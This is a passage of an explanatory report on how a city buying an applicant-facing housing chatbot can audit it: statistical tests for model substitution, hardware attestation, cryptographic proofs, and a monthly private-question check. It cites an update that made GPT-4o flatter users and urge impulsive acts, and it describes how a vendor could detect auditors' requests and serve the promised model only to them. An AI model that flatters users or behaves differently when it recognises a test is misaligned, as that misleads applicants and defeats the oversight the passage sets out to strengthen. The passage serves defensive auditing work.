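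The copy without filters may be hard to get if the developer runs the filters on its own servers. In that case the vendor can ask the developer for a record of which replies the filters blocked, and the evaluator can compare the questions whose replies were blocked with the rest. This is weaker evidence than repeating the questions without the filters, but it may still show that the filters tend to block replies to applicants who mention violence.

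Payment is harder to arrange, because an evaluator paid by the vendor has a reason to please it, and a vendor may distrust one paid by the union. The buyer could choose the evaluator and include the cost in the purchase price. In Germany, the employer pays for an expert when a works council has to assess AI, and the Platform Work Directive has a similar rule for larger platforms.

Governments could spare small buyers part of this work. Brundage and colleagues propose that public procurement rules require leading developers to undergo outside audits, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. If a large buyer such as GSA made an audit and a published summary a condition of sale, a city could read the summary for free and spend its money on testing the prompt, the leaflets and the filters.

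## Checking that the disclosed model is the one in use

If the vendor serves applicants a different version from the one tested, the test results may not apply to it, and applicants are unlikely to notice the difference. Two large companies had problems of this kind in April 2025.

LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta submitted a different version of its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, from the one it released. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did credit the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version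 gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released model came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A buyer who chose Maverick for its original score would have received a model that voters liked much less.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. On Sunday 27 April it changed the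 system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the update, the update with a new prompt, and the old model again.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A chatbot's claim to be a particular model does not prove that it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from three companies other than Meta generally claimed to be Llama when a line in their system prompts told them they were. Even without such a line, models rarely stated their own size correctly.

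Comparing answers works better. Suppose the housing chatbot's vendor buys access to a model through a reseller, and an auditor wants to check that the reseller supplies the right model. The auditor asks the developer's own service 100 times to pick red, green or blue, then does the same with the reseller's service, using the same settings. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, and these tendencies differ from one model to another.

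| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Reseller's service | 50 | 35 | 15 |

If both services run the same model, the best estimate of its habits comes from all 200 answers together. Each service should then give about 60 blue, 27.5 green and 12.5 red. For each of the six cells, the auditor squares the gap between the actual and expected number and divides by the expected number. The sum, called chi-squared, measures how different the two rows are:

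χ² = 2 × (10²/60 + 7.5²/27.5 + 2.5²/12.5) ≈ 8.4

To find out how often chance alone would produce a sum this large, the auditor pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the sum. The auditor repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a sum of 8.4 or more, here about 1.5 percent.

A p-value of 1.5 percent means that if 100 honest resellers took the test, one or two would do this badly. It does not mean that the reseller is 98.5 percent likely to be cheating. An auditor who tries five different questions has about a 7 percent chance of getting at least one result this extreme from an honest reseller, and so has to combine the five results into one before drawing a conclusion.

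Longer answers almost never match exactly, so the auditor needs a measure of how similar two texts are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If answers from the same service are more similar to one another than to the other service's answers, the services probably differ.

In summer 2024 they used this test on 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models, and the test compared each endpoint's answers with those produced by the weights Meta had published. Answers from eleven endpoints differed measurably, some by as much as a completely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

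The test could not establish why the answers differed. A company might have swapped the model, rounded its weights to save memory (quantization), or handled a setting differently. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

### What newer tests catch and miss

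Substitution is a greater risk with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three resellers that did not disclose where their access came from. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check that matches a model's answers against those of known models. Two of the resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints most resembled a small open-weight model from another company. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the identity check missed 5 percent of substitutions, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 19 percent.

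A service could pass the identity check and still perform poorly. The check identified all three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. At two of the three resellers, nothing in the check's results indicated the problem, but marking the answers would have revealed it.

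*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the colour example, in which the auditor asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each. The paper reports trials on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time when a reseller had replaced the model either completely or not at all. One audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus at most a dollar for reusable reference answers.

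However, the test also reacts to changes in settings. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time the researchers made a larger change, such as giving it a persona, even though the model was the same. An auditor comparing the housing chatbot with the bare model would therefore probably get an alarm just because the vendor had added a system prompt. This makes the test more suitable for a vendor checking its reseller than for a city checking its vendor.

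A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. This is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test did no better than chance at detecting a model with rounded weights when that model handled only a fifth of requests.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for dilution. The test runs the promised model on the auditor's own computer and calculates how unlikely that model would be to give each of the service's answers. An unusual setting tends to make all the answers more likely or all of them less likely, so the test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that still stand out. Across 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, it raised a false alarm at most 7 percent of the time. The table gives its detection rates when the service was supposed to run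 Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, but sent a tenth of requests to something else.

| Substitute | Answers tested | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Short | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | Short | 83% | 98% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | Short | 33% | 62% |
| The previous release, from the developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% |

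The test is weakest when a vendor substitutes an older version of the promised model, which the vendor can easily excuse by saying it forgot to upgrade. The test also requires the promised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a closed model.

An auditor who has no reference model can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make the service give the same one of those words every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes was a redirection of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost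 about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

This method detects that something has changed but not what. The change may also be accidental. The same paper mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Attestation by secure hardware

All these tests infer the model from its answers. With attestation, the computer that runs the model provides signed evidence of what it has loaded. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can run programs in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The process has four steps:

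1. The developer, or an auditor who has tested the model, publishes a hash of the weights, the same kind of short code that can seal a log.
2. When the vendor starts the system, the hardware calculates a hash of the program it has loaded, and that program calculates one of the weights.
3. The hardware signs both hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

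If the hashes match, the buyer knows that this computer is running that program with those weights. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Somebody independent must also have read the program, because a program with a matching hash could still forward questions to another model. With a closed model, the buyer has to rely on whoever published the hash. The evidence covers the system prompt and the leaflets only if the vendor includes them in the measurement.

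Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B, a small model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced about 3 percent less text per second, and users waited 16 percent longer for the first word. With one request at a time, it produced about 15 percent less text per second. These figures may not apply to the largest current models, because those run on many chips that constantly exchange data. The bigger obstacle for buyers is that only the vendor can set this up.

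### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without requiring the buyer to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that is tied to one exact set of weights but does not reveal them. For each answer, the vendor calculates a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The buyer still has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, and needs some assurance that the committed model is the one the evaluator tested.

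These proofs are far too slow for a live chatbot. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. By 2024, the zkLLM method could handle a language model with 13 billion weights, but each proof still took several minutes (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Many current models are much larger. A vendor could reduce the computation by proving only a few answers that the buyer picks at random afterwards, if it kept the exact inputs and settings.

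A cheaper option is to rerun answers. A model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the vendor discloses the seed, an auditor with the weights can repeat an answer and compare the two word by word. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with statistical tests, which only check whether answers are typical of the model. The comparison has to allow for small differences between computers. For a closed model, only the developer or an evaluator it trusts with the weights could make it.

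Neither attestation nor a proof shows whether the model behaves well. OpenAI could have attested to every answer from the flattering version of GPT-4o, and all the hashes would have matched, because the company was running the model it had approved. Both methods are useful mainly for showing that a good evaluation applies to the system in use, so they do little for a buyer who has no evaluation.

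### When the vendor knows who is testing

A vendor can pass an audit by using the promised model only for the auditor's requests, which it might recognise by the account, the network address or the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions and use the promised model only for those. Statistical tests are especially easy to recognise because they can repeat a request, such as to pick a colour, 50 times, which few real applicants to a housing office would do. A vendor could also attest to one computer and serve applicants from another, so the buyer's software should check the signature on the same connection that carries applicants' questions.

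An auditor can be given a different model from other users without deliberate fraud. Companies often try a new version on a small share of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and an auditor's account may not be among them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a provider caught deceiving auditors would suffer more than one caught making an unannounced update. That gives a large developer good reason to stay honest, but an anonymous reseller has less reason to. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

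The auditor should test without notice, spreading the questions over several days and different devices and using ordinary accounts if the chatbot requires them. The questions should resemble real messages and go through the public website, as they should when a model might recognise a test. The contract should give general permission for unannounced tests, so that the auditor doesn't have to ask before each one.

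The auditor can also test directly for special treatment by asking the chatbot the same 200 questions twice, once from an account the vendor knows and once from ordinary accounts. Suppose the known account gets 2 wrong answers and the ordinary accounts get 14. If the questions differ in substance, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 200 comparisons. The auditor should alternate between the accounts over the same days, because an update between two separate rounds could also explain the gap.

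The auditor can use the logs to check whether the test conversations had the same model, prompt and filter versions as applicants' conversations from the same hours. A dishonest vendor could falsely record the same versions for both, so the auditor should also take a random sample of applicants' questions, remove personal details, ask them again and compare the new answers with the logged ones. If the logged answers were clearly worse, the vendor would have to explain why.

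### A monthly check for the housing office

The housing office can detect changes in its chatbot by comparing it with the version it accepted, without a reference model or special hardware. This comparison can reveal a change of prompt, leaflet or filter as well as a change of model, which is an advantage here because any of these changes can mislead applicants.

1. **Write private questions.** Before the service starts, a caseworker writes 20 questions with definite answers and does not give them to the vendor. During the acceptance test, the office asks each one ten times through the public website and marks every answer as right, wrong or a referral. These 200 marks are the baseline.
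2. **Repeat them every month.** The office asks the same questions in the same way, and the same caseworker marks the answers, ideally without knowing which month they come from.
3. **Record the versions.** The office notes the identifiers of the model, system prompt, filters and leaflets from the logs, along with any changes its own staff have made.
4. **Compare the marks.** For each question, the office counts how many of the ten marks differ from the baseline. If a question had ten right answers and now has seven right and three wrong, the count is three. The office adds up the counts for all 20 questions.
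5. **Apply the alarm threshold.** A short program shuffles the old and new marks within each question a few thousand times and recalculates the total. The alarm goes off if the real total is higher than in 99 percent of the shuffles.
6. **Ask the vendor.** If a second round of questions confirms the alarm, the office sends the vendor a question that the contract obliges it to answer within, say, ten working days.

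The office should choose the threshold before it sees any results. With a threshold of 95 percent, an unchanged chatbot would have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year of monthly checks. At 99 percent, the chance is about 11 percent. But a stricter threshold misses more real changes. One outdated leaflet may affect only one question and barely change the total, so the office should also investigate any question that the chatbot used to answer correctly and now mostly gets wrong, whatever the total.

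The vendor will see the private questions in its logs once the office asks them. To check whether the vendor has prepared the chatbot for them, the caseworker can add five new questions of similar difficulty each month. If the chatbot keeps doing well on the old questions but does badly on the new ones over several months, the old ones are probably no longer a fair test. When the income limits change, the office needs new correct answers and a new baseline for the affected questions.

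The question to the vendor could read: "Since our last check, have you or any supplier changed the model, system prompt, retrieval data, filters or settings, or sent any of our requests to a different model? If so, what changed, and when?" This covers changes the vendor considered too minor for a change notice. The contractual duty to answer matters because when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

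The office can use the recorded versions to judge the answer. If the alarm coincides with a new prompt version, the vendor can restore the old prompt and the office can repeat the questions. If the alarm goes off but every identifier is the same, either something the log doesn't record has changed or the log is wrong, and the office should ask the vendor to find out which. If an identifier has changed but the alarm hasn't gone off, the office should still repeat its full acceptance test, because 20 questions cover only a small part of what applicants ask.
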